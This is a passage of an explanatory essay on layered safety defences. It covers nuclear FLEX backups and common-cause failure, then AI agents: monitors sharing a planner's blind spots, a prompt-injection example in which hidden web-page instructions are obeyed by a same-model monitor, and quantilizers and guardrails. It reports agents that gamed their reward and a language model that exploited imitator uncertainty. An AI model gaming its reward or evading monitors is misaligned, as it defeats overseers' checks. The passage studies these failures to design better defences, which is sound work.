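Unlike a car, a software agent can stop instantly and doesn't need a safe place to pull over. But the harm from stopping still depends on where it was in its task, as with the half-moved patient records. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's holiday to a later date, and a monitor stops it after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has bought the new one. The agent can do no more damage, but the customer has no flight, and the price may rise before someone notices.

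If the agent had bought the new flight first, the same interruption would have left her with two flights, which is expensive but would not strand her. Designers can therefore order the steps so that an interruption between any two leaves a tolerable result. They need to know which intermediate states are harmful, but not why the agent might stop.

For some tasks, database engineers have a stronger method, which is to group several changes into a transaction that the database either completes or undoes as a whole. If a program crashes halfway through a bank transfer, the money returns to the first account. This works inside one database, but an agent cannot simply undo an email it has sent or a payment it has made to another company. For longer tasks, engineers sometimes pair each step with a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment. Some steps have no compensating step, and an agent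 should take those as late as possible or ask for approval first.

Like a vehicle, an agent can stop in several ways. It can freeze at once, finish the current step, return to the last safe point, or hand the task to a person with a record of what it has done. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong. If an airline's website is down, the agent can still use its own record to undo its earlier steps. If the record is wrong, an agent that tries to undo its work may cancel a booking it never made, repeating Cruise's mistake of using a faulty picture of the situation to clean up after the fault. Freezing is safer in that case because the agent doesn't need to know what has already happened.

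A system that stops can still harm others. When several databases have to make a change together, each one locks the records involved, guarantees that it can make the change and waits for an instruction from a coordinator. If the coordinator fails before sending the instruction, a database that has reached this point can neither make the change nor cancel it on its own. Its data remain consistent, but other programs that need the locked records have to wait, as traffic does behind a robotaxi stopped at an intersection where the traffic lights are out.

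Companies that run many copies of one agent should expect this on a larger scale. One faulty update to a shared tool could stop a thousand agents within a minute, each holding locks on records and needing an answer from a human supervisor. Before deployment, the company would need to decide which locks expire automatically, which tasks a supervisor sees first, and how long the last agent in the queue can safely wait.

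## Does the backup survive what defeated the first defence?

A backup is worth little if the event that disabled the first defence disables the backup too. Engineers call this common-cause failure. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood reached both the seawater pumps and the emergency generators. In San Francisco, a power cut left hundreds of robotaxis waiting for the same overloaded remote workers.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

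Suppose two defences each fail 1 time in 100. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing, both will fail 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each defence's failures come from causes that disable both. Reliability engineers call this share β, and a simple version of their model is

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

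where p is the chance that each defence fails. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and coincidences only 0.00008. Both defences therefore fail about 1 time in 1,000, roughly ten times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

A third copy barely helps. Three independent defences would fail together once in a million times, but if the shared causes disable all three, they still fail together about once in 1,000 times. Designers have to make the shared causes rarer or choose a backup that those causes do not affect.

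### The list of hazards behind the storage shed

Portable equipment has to survive the event before a crew can use it. In its FLEX guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute therefore asks operators to consider five classes of external hazard: earthquakes, floods, high winds such as hurricanes and tornadoes, snow and ice with extreme cold, and extreme heat. Operators identify which apply to their site and choose storage to suit. Loesch and colleagues describe the storage as dedicated, secure buildings designed to withstand external hazards.

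To design such a building, engineers need a list of hazards and a severity for each. Volcanic ash, which is not in any of the five classes, could clog the air filters of both installed and portable diesel engines.

Engineers may underestimate the severity of even a listed hazard. The 2019 rule requires reasonable protection only up to the severity of the plant's design basis, so a flood high enough to overwhelm the installed generators could also reach a shed built to the same standard.

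### The dispute over newer flood and earthquake estimates

Many design-basis figures are decades old, so after Fukushima the NRC told operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, roughly two-thirds of US plants face greater hazards than they were designed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new flood height for intense local rain was more than 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the original figure. Power Magazine reports that the NRC ordered 33 plants to carry out seismic risk assessments because their new estimates exceeded the design basis.

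The NRC staff's draft of the 2019 rule would have required operators to protect FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. The commissioners removed this requirement. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, three Republicans voted for the final rule and two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, voted against it.

*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), a memorandum by the Commission's secretary, gives the majority's reasons. They depend partly on the NRC's "backfit" rule, under which a new requirement for an existing plant must bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost, unless it is necessary for adequate protection of the public or for compliance with existing rules. The majority concluded that the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection and that no new information changed this.

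The draft would also have set rules on staffing, communications, training and drills. The majority found no basis for expecting that moving these subjects from guidance into the regulation would substantially improve safety. For floods and earthquakes, the majority relied on a separate process in which the NRC examines each plant's new estimates and can modify, suspend or revoke its licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), notes that the Commission chose a performance-based requirement to keep the strategies flexible.

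Baran set out his dissent in a letter to two senators, published by the NRC (2019). He wrote that operators now had to prepare their FLEX equipment only for "old, outdated hazards". He called the decision a U-turn because the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that updated standards were necessary for adequate protection, and nobody who commented on the proposed rule had questioned the requirement. He also argued that the plant-by-plant process was never meant to replace a general rule, and that climate change would make old flood estimates even less reliable.

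The majority's approach can produce the same protection as the draft rule at any plant where the NRC orders it. Operators also had a method for checking their strategies against the new estimates, since NEI (2016) had expanded the FLEX guide's section on such assessments for earthquakes. But Baran has the better argument about common causes. If a plant protects its installed and portable generators only up to the same flood level, β may be close to 1 for higher floods, and adding pumps to the same shed will not lower it.

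### "Barely beyond design basis"

The Union of Concerned Scientists had raised a wider objection at an NRC briefing in July 2014. It rated progress on FLEX as good, and was pleased that plants had more equipment and no longer assumed that power would return within a few hours. But it had a fairly large caveat, arguing that many of the remaining assumptions were too favourable and turned events beyond the design basis into "barely beyond design basis" events.

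Its main example was Pilgrim, a now-closed plant in Massachusetts. The owner, Entergy, kept FLEX equipment in two places so that a tornado would not destroy all of it, and the NRC assumed that extreme weather would affect only one of them. The group mocked this as a "2,400 foot rule" (about 730 metres) and pointed out that the tornado that hit Moore, Oklahoma, in 2013 devastated a much larger area. Even if the equipment survived, the crew might not clear the debris in time to use it.

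Pilgrim's portable pumps also worked only at low pressure. Operators first had to lower the reactor's pressure by other means, and if they could not, a dozen connection points would be useless. The plan assumed that the plant's instruments would keep working and that an installed cooling system would draw water from its second-choice source. The group also wanted better monitoring of the storage sheds, where a heater might fail or debris might block the ventilation without anyone noticing.

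The industry can answer some of this by pointing to its storage buildings, its spare sets, and the off-site centres that can replace equipment lost on site. In its 2019 decision, the regulator said that the existing orders provided adequate protection and that guidance could deal with matters such as training and drills. Off-site equipment is the most convincing answer, because a tornado in Massachusetts will not damage a warehouse in another region. But the plant still depends on its installed equipment until the delivery arrives, and this answer leaves open how the crew would lower the reactor's pressure if that equipment failed.

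### How often portable equipment fails in tests

*FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), prepared for an association of plant owners, compiles maintenance records from 99 US plants. The records run from the start of each FLEX programme to about 2019.

| Portable equipment | Units | Failures to start | Estimated chance of failing to start | Estimated failures per hour of running |
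|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 180 | 67 in 1,549 attempts | 4.4% | 0.010 |
| Combustion turbine generators | 20 | 7 in 226 | 3.3% | 0.019 |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 256 | 75 in 2,236 | 3.4% | 0.016 |
| Motor-driven positive-displacement pumps | 76 | 3 in 475 | 0.7% | 0.016 |
| Air compressors | 54 | 6 in 263 | 2.5% | 0.028 |

A portable diesel generator fails to start about 1 time in 23. Results varied widely between sites. One recorded 8 failures in 28 attempts, and another recorded none in 104. At a site that has two generators but needs only one, both fail to start about 1 time in 530 if their failures are independent, but about 1 time in 170 if a tenth of the failures affect both.

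The generators' ability to run for days is harder to assess, because they ran for only about 36 minutes per start on average. If the hourly failure rate stayed constant, about 22 per cent of generators that started would fail within 24 hours.

These figures may be too pessimistic. Some failures came from faults in new equipment that operators have since corrected, and Degonish counted failures that a crew could have fixed within 15 minutes, such as a flat battery. But he estimated many of the start attempts from maintenance schedules. NRC auditors who examined an earlier draft also worried that some machines had run without a full load, which could hide faults in their cooling systems (*Regulatory Audit Summary*, 2020).

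Montecalvo (2020) used the same draft in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* to compare portable equipment with similar installed equipment. Portable diesel generators failed to start three times as often and failed while running five times as often. For motor-driven positive-displacement pumps, the ratios were 8.7 and 80. The owners later revised their analysis after criticism of its methods, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

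The draft had no common-cause analysis, although the owners' group said it might add one later. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause parameters from the NRC's failure data, but engineers cannot assume those values fit portable machines. Two generators kept in one shed may both fail because of a cold night, a batch of bad fuel or a mechanic who made the same mistake on each.

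### The people who connect it

People also have to move, connect and run the equipment. Older methods for estimating human error treated such work as infeasible, so analysts could not give a plant credit for it. In *Applying HRA to FLEX*, Xing, Kichline and colleagues (2020) asked six experts to estimate the chance of error in five tasks for the NRC. Three of the experts came from the agency and three from industry. The tasks included connecting pumps and generators, refilling water tanks, and deciding to declare an extended loss of power.

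The experts gave higher error probabilities than analysts usually give for control-room actions in an emergency, even though they assumed the crew had enough time. They blamed the difficult scenarios, a lack of hands-on experience, and training requirements that did not specify how often crews should practise. They thought using the equipment in less extreme incidents would make crews more familiar with it and show whether it worked.

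*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020) reports a second study, which included visits to two plants and more detailed scenarios. By then operators had improved their programmes, and the study found the actions more reliable. The analysts' estimates mostly agreed within a factor of ten, which is good for this field but still a wide range. If estimates of the chance of a crew error run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the crew could be more or less reliable than a generator that fails to start 1 time in 23.

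The event that stopped the installed equipment can also make the crew's work harder. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2025), in *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation*, study an earthquake that cuts a plant's power and may also block the roads used to bring in mobile power supplies. Spare equipment does not solve this problem if every lorry needs the same road, or if the same tired crew has to connect both pumps.

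### Two plants that lost the grid

Degonish's records cover only tests and maintenance, so they don't show how the equipment performs in a disaster. Two real losses of grid power provide less evidence about that than one might expect.

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, cut off the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators supplied power until the grid returned the next day. The same storm also threatened this backup, because debris began to clog a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators. Operators had to bypass the strainer.

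Portable equipment stayed in reserve at Duane Arnold because the installed generators kept working. The NRC later estimated that the event had about an 8 in 10,000 chance of causing core damage. According to Cooper and Franklin, the agency's plant risk models already included FLEX portable equipment by the end of 2020, so it presumably lowered that estimate. The event shows why a reserve is desirable, but not whether the crew could have used it in time.

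The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022, had lost all grid power ten times by autumn 2025. The tenth loss lasted a month. Installed diesel generators powered the cooling throughout, so this too is evidence for installed rather than portable equipment. The six reactors also needed little cooling because they had been out of operation for years.

At Zaporizhzhia, portable generators would have shared some of the fixed generators' vulnerabilities, because both burn diesel that lorries have to bring through a war zone. The plant's staff did replace its water supply after an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 and the reservoir that fed the plant drained away. They drilled 11 wells to keep the cooling ponds filled. The wells worked partly because they draw on a different source of water and partly because the idle reactors needed so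 little.

### Monitors that share the planner's blind spots

Several safety components in an AI system can depend on the same sensor, training data or learned representation. A second camera helps if mud covers the first one's lens. But if engineers train a planner and its monitor on the same images, both may fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume.

A shared learned representation is harder to spot. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure in systems where one model both predicts the future and scores possible actions. The model's internal state may be identical for two situations because they have the same expected reward, even though only one is dangerous. If the planner and the monitor both read this state, the monitor cannot distinguish the two situations, however carefully engineers have verified its rules.

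The components can share errors even if they no longer share parts. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on experience imagined by a world model can retain the model's biases after it stops using the model. The policy's mistakes may then pass a test in the same imagined world. The value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is from the system being tested.

Separate development does not guarantee independence either. In an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without working together. The programs were individually reliable, but in a million tests, two or more of them failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

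Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier how this can happen. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. For two programs written separately, averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose two programs each have a 0.002 chance of failing on the 98 per cent of inputs that are easy, and a 0.4 chance on the 2 per cent that are hard. Each program fails on about 1 input in 100. Both fail on about 1 in 310, rather than the 1 in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent, because the same inputs are hard for both. Unlisted conditions may well be among these hard inputs, since none of the developers prepared for them.

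Large language models also make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. A monitor that compares its own answer with the planner's will raise no alarm when both make the same mistake. The result concerns exam-style questions, though, so it does not give a value of β for a planner and monitor in a vehicle.

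Engineers can measure how often both defences in their own system miss the same thing. Suppose a planner and a monitor each miss 100 of 10,000 recorded obstacles. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about one obstacle. If they both miss 40, the monitor catches only 60 per cent of the planner's misses, although it detects 99 per cent of obstacles overall. The 60 per cent figure is the one that matters for a backup, but it may still be too optimistic for an unlisted condition, which is unlikely to appear in the recordings.

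Two different methods can do better than two copies of one. Suppose that in the calculation above, the 2 per cent of inputs that are hard for the monitor are all easy for the planner, and vice versa. Both would then fail together only about 1 time in 28,000, less often than if their errors were independent. Pairing a camera with a brake test comes closer to this than using two cameras.

Designers can make a software agent's backup more independent by giving it different inputs from the agent. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, a monitor that runs on the same language model and reads the same page may obey them too. A conventional program that receives only the agent's payment requests, and blocks any above a fixed limit, is never exposed to the attacker's text. But it also lacks the context to recognise a small fraudulent payment, so this independence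 makes it less able to detect some harm.

The delivery vehicle's emergency stop fails this test on the spilled cargo because it needs grip, as normal braking does. A second brake computer or a spare hydraulic circuit would not help, since both act through the same four tyres. If the lane ahead is clear, the vehicle might do better to roll across the film without braking and stop on the dry road beyond it.

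## What remains of the guarantee

Suppose the engineers of the delivery vehicle have proved that it causes harm on at most one trip in a hundred million, as long as their world model holds. They then add a runtime monitor and a fallback for trips on which the model does not hold. Together, the proof and these additions support a bound on the rate of harm across all trips, but this bound is much weaker than the one they proved.

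### A bound for the whole system

Let d be the chance that a trip meets an unlisted condition. The calculation needs four more numbers:

- e is the proved limit on the chance of harm when the model holds.
- m is the chance that the monitor misses an unlisted condition.
- h is the chance of harm if the monitor misses it.
- f is the chance of harm if the monitor detects it and the fallback takes over.

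On a share 1 − d of trips, the proof applies and the chance of harm is at most e. On the rest, the monitor either misses the condition, which leads to harm with chance h, or detects it, which still leads to harm with chance f. Adding these cases gives

P(harm) ≤ (1 − d)e + d[mh + (1 − m)f]

As an invented example, let d be 0.001, e 0.00000001, m 0.1, h 0.1 and f 0.01. The bracket is then 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019, and the whole bound is about 0.000019, or 19 harmful trips per million. With no monitor or fallback, the bound would be about dh = 0.0001, or 100 per million. The proved figure is 0.01 per million. The general defence removes about four-fifths of the risk, but the remaining risk is still about 1,900 times the proved figure.

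| Change to the example | Harmful trips per million, at most |
|---|---|
| none | 19 |
| the proof is perfect (e = 0) | 19 |
| the monitor misses nothing (m = 0) | 10 |
| the fallback is always safe (f = 0) | 10 |
| the fallback is no safer than carrying on (f = 0.1) | 100 |
| unlisted conditions are ten times rarer (d = 0.0001) | 1.9 |
| unlisted conditions are ten times more common (d = 0.01) | 190 |

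Unlisted conditions account for more than 99.9 per cent of the bound, so a better proof of the same property would hardly change the bound. If the condition that makes normal driving fail also makes the fallback fail, as spilled cargo can, f rises towards h and the benefit disappears. Without a better monitor or fallback, the unlisted part would fall to the proved figure only if unlisted conditions occurred on about one trip in 1.9 million.

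### Why nobody can read d off the list

Engineers can look up how often heavy snow falls on a route, but the list of attributes gives no frequency for conditions it leaves out. A world model's record of accurate predictions doesn't provide one either. Wang and colleagues warn that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe, since errors can also come from observations, planning or execution.

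Counting surprises on the road covers only those that engineers recognise. If they record none in n independent trips, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such surprises is below about 3/n. But a vehicle that crosses a clear film without braking, for example, may leave no record that anything was wrong.

They could instead count harmful trips and skip the separate estimates. By the same rule, about 158,000 trips without harm, which is feasible for a large fleet, would support a limit of 19 harmful trips per million. Supporting the proved figure this way would take 300 million trips, so testing can check the weaker claim about the whole system long before the stronger claim in the proof.

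Such tests apply only if future trips resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them. The test record would then make the vehicles look safer than they are, even if nobody had changed them.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines risk assessments for particle physics experiments, similarly argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only if its main argument is correct, and that this matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. Even someone who mostly trusts the proof should adjust the figure. If she gives the proved figure a 90 per cent chance of being right for all trips and the figure of 19 per million a 10 per cent chance, her weighted average is about 190 times the proved figure.

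The formula suggests that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can disprove every risk of dropping a pencil. Someone may have overlooked a condition there too, but very few conditions could turn a falling pencil into a disaster, so h is tiny, which it is not for a vehicle at motorway speed.

### What false alarms add

The bound so far leaves out harm from needless fallbacks. Let a be the chance of a false alarm on a trip where the model holds, and c the chance that the resulting fallback causes harm. False alarms then add at most (1 − d)ac to the bound. With a at 0.01 and c at 0.001, they add about 10 harmful trips per million, for a total of 29.

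If a needless stop is as dangerous as a necessary one, c is 0.01 and the total rises to about 119 per million. The vehicle would then be safer without the fallback, at 100 per million. In general, the fallback reduces the bound only if

(1 − d)ac < d(1 − m)(h − f)

In the example, the right-hand side is 81 per million. If unlisted conditions were ten times rarer, it would be 8.1 per million, and even the safer kind of needless stops would do more harm than the fallback prevents. Designers therefore need at least a rough estimate of d to know whether a fallback is worth having.

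### An allowance for errors in the model

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues can be calculated without figures for the monitor or fallback. If the chance of a model error at each step is at most ε, the chance of at least one error in a trip of n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly nε when nε is small. For a half-hour trip with one step per second, a d of 0.001 corresponds to an ε of about one in 1.8 million.

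This calculation counts every model failure as harm, so it allows for 1,000 harmful trips per million. Without a fallback, the vehicle in the example has a limit of 100 per million, because only a tenth of its unlisted conditions lead to harm. The allowance gives a weaker guarantee than the original and still assumes a value for ε. A general defence can improve on it if engineers have evidence for m, h and f.

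The same arithmetic applies to doubt about the proof as a whole. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that such doubt is nearly always present and needs formal treatment. If an engineer thinks the proof has a 0.001 probability of being wrong and can say nothing about what happens in that case, she also has to allow for about 1,000 harmful trips per million. This doubt differs from d because a mistake in the proof could affect every trip by every vehicle, while spilled cargo affects only a few.

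Engineers can estimate the model's errors during operation instead of fixing an allowance in advance. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a learned world model predicts the system's next internal state, and a separate function scores how safe that state is. The system compares predictions with observations and adjusts the score to correct overconfidence. This helps when a condition changes something the model predicts. But the safety score comes from examples of known safe and unsafe behaviour, so it may still be high in a state that is dangerous in a new way.

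### Properties that hold in every world

Engineers can remove d from the calculation by proving a property of the system's own outputs, as with Sha's sorting program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens.

No condition on the road, listed or unlisted, can make such a property false, provided the hardware works as described. This approach therefore restores a full-strength guarantee, but for a narrower claim than "nobody gets hurt". Harm is still possible when the property holds. A thief can log in with stolen credentials, and the synthesiser may accept a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on its list.

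Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels of rigour in one system, for instance by modelling sensors very strictly and human behaviour more loosely.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A system that searches hard for the best plan can create conditions its designers didn't list, because the highest-scoring plan may exploit something they forgot to include. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a "quantilizer" that limits this risk. It starts from a baseline, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

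The quantilizer can choose no action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the baseline's when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. This limit holds even if the designers do not know what the cost is. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that experienced drivers would choose leads to a disaster that the score does not measure. If that plan has the highest score, an ordinary optimiser chooses it every time, while a quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses it at most once in 1,000 times.

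The guarantee assumes that the baseline is safe enough in the situation at hand. Drivers who cannot see the film of spilled cargo would brake on it as usual, so most of the baseline plans would fail there and the quantilizer would offer little protection. It offers more protection when conditions are ordinary and the danger comes from a strange plan.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) also asks where trusted baselines come from and how designers should choose the level of risk. Lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Repeated choices increase the risk. If a system quantilizes separately at each of three steps with q at 0.1, a disastrous sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the factor to 10, but requires a baseline distribution over whole plans.

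Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee fails if the score can omit unlimited benefits as well as costs. Suppose a baseline consists of ten equally likely plans. One has a hidden cost of 100 and another a hidden benefit of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer that keeps only the top-scoring tenth may always choose the harmful plan. The two hidden effects could be any size, so the loss has no limit.

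In Carey's experiments, agents learned two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. Those trained only to maximise the stated score exploited it in all three. One simulated robot, rewarded for leaning forward, leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents on the designer's true measure. The best quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of people at one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained systems only approximated quantilizers, which may explain part of the difference.

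In practice, the baseline is often a learned imitation of trusted people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a related method that penalises an agent for departing from such an imitation. In an unprecedented situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The agent can then take those actions for only a small penalty. For an idealised imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this penalty that does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

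A quantilizer has a similar weakness. If trusted drivers would never take an action but the imitator gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may take it one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with the penalty they studied and found that the model exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that requests help when it is unsure, but the ideal version requires too much computation.

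### The most cautious plausible theory

A system can consult several theories of the world and act on the most worrying plausible answer, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If even the most pessimistic member judges an action safe enough, the action is safe enough, because the member who is right must agree.

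Their method weights each theory by how plausible it is given the data. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any of the theories kept.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has three theories about the road ahead:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm if the vehicle continues |
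|---|---|---|
| normal grip | 0.90 | 0.00000001 |
| reduced grip | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| almost no grip | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With α at 0.05, the vehicle keeps the first two theories and the bound is 0.02. Bengio and colleagues prove that such a bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight. If this weight was 0.1 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.005. The vehicle must then also keep the third theory, which raises the bound to 0.5. As a result, the vehicle would refuse to continue even though it is probably on a normal road.

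The same tension appeared in an experiment in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with random payouts. A payout above a threshold caused an "explosion" that ended the episode. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few options, and explosions were frequent. Small risks also accumulated. If each of 25 choices has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93 per cent.

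The method cannot restore the original guarantee for an unlisted condition, because it requires the true theory to be in the collection. If that theory is missing, its initial weight is zero and no positive α meets the requirement. Ma and colleagues likewise want systems to keep their safety conclusions conditional on stated assumptions. Designers can add a theory that braking may fail for any reason, which covers the spill without naming it. But they must then specify how often braking fails, so they again face the problem of estimating d.

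*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a system that uses a set of models to decide when to hand control to a known backup. Before each action, the system uses every model to estimate the expected cost of the backup taking over after that action. It adds the highest estimate to the cost so far, and if the total would reach a fixed limit, it switches to the backup for good. With a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.6, it may take an action if the highest estimate is 0.3, but it switches if the highest estimate is 0.5. This bounds the expected cost of the whole run, including the time under the backup, as long as at least one of the models describes the world correctly.

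### Limits on possible damage

A cap limits how much harm a system can do, whatever the cause. If an event can cause damage of at most L, the expected damage per trip is at most L times the chance of harm. Even with no estimate of that chance, the expected damage cannot exceed L.

Speed is a natural quantity to limit in a vehicle because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A 3-tonne delivery vehicle has about 940 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 25 metres per second and 150 kilojoules at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so at the lower speed it would crash on the spilled cargo with about a sixth as much energy.

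Designers can cap a software agent's spending or permissions. An agent that can spend at most £100 a day cannot spend more than £3,000 in 30 days, even if an attacker controls it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that people can slow down or switch off remotely. Such limits concern the machine itself, so engineers may be able to prove that they hold.

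A cap limits damage only if it holds and the damage depends on the quantity it restricts. A limit on motor power may not hold a vehicle to 36 km/h on an icy hill, and even a slow collision can be disastrous if it ruptures a tanker. An agent with no permission to spend money could still publish a customer's medical records. A company that runs 1,000 agents with a limit of £100 a day each could lose £100,000 a day, so it also needs a limit on the total.

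A cap replaces the original guarantee with a weaker one, because it allows frequent harm as long as each event is small. It also makes the system less useful and sometimes creates new danger. On a motorway, a vehicle limited to 36 km/h may cause the collisions that the limit was meant to make less severe. Designers might therefore keep the vehicle off motorways, or lower its speed only where slower traffic is normal.
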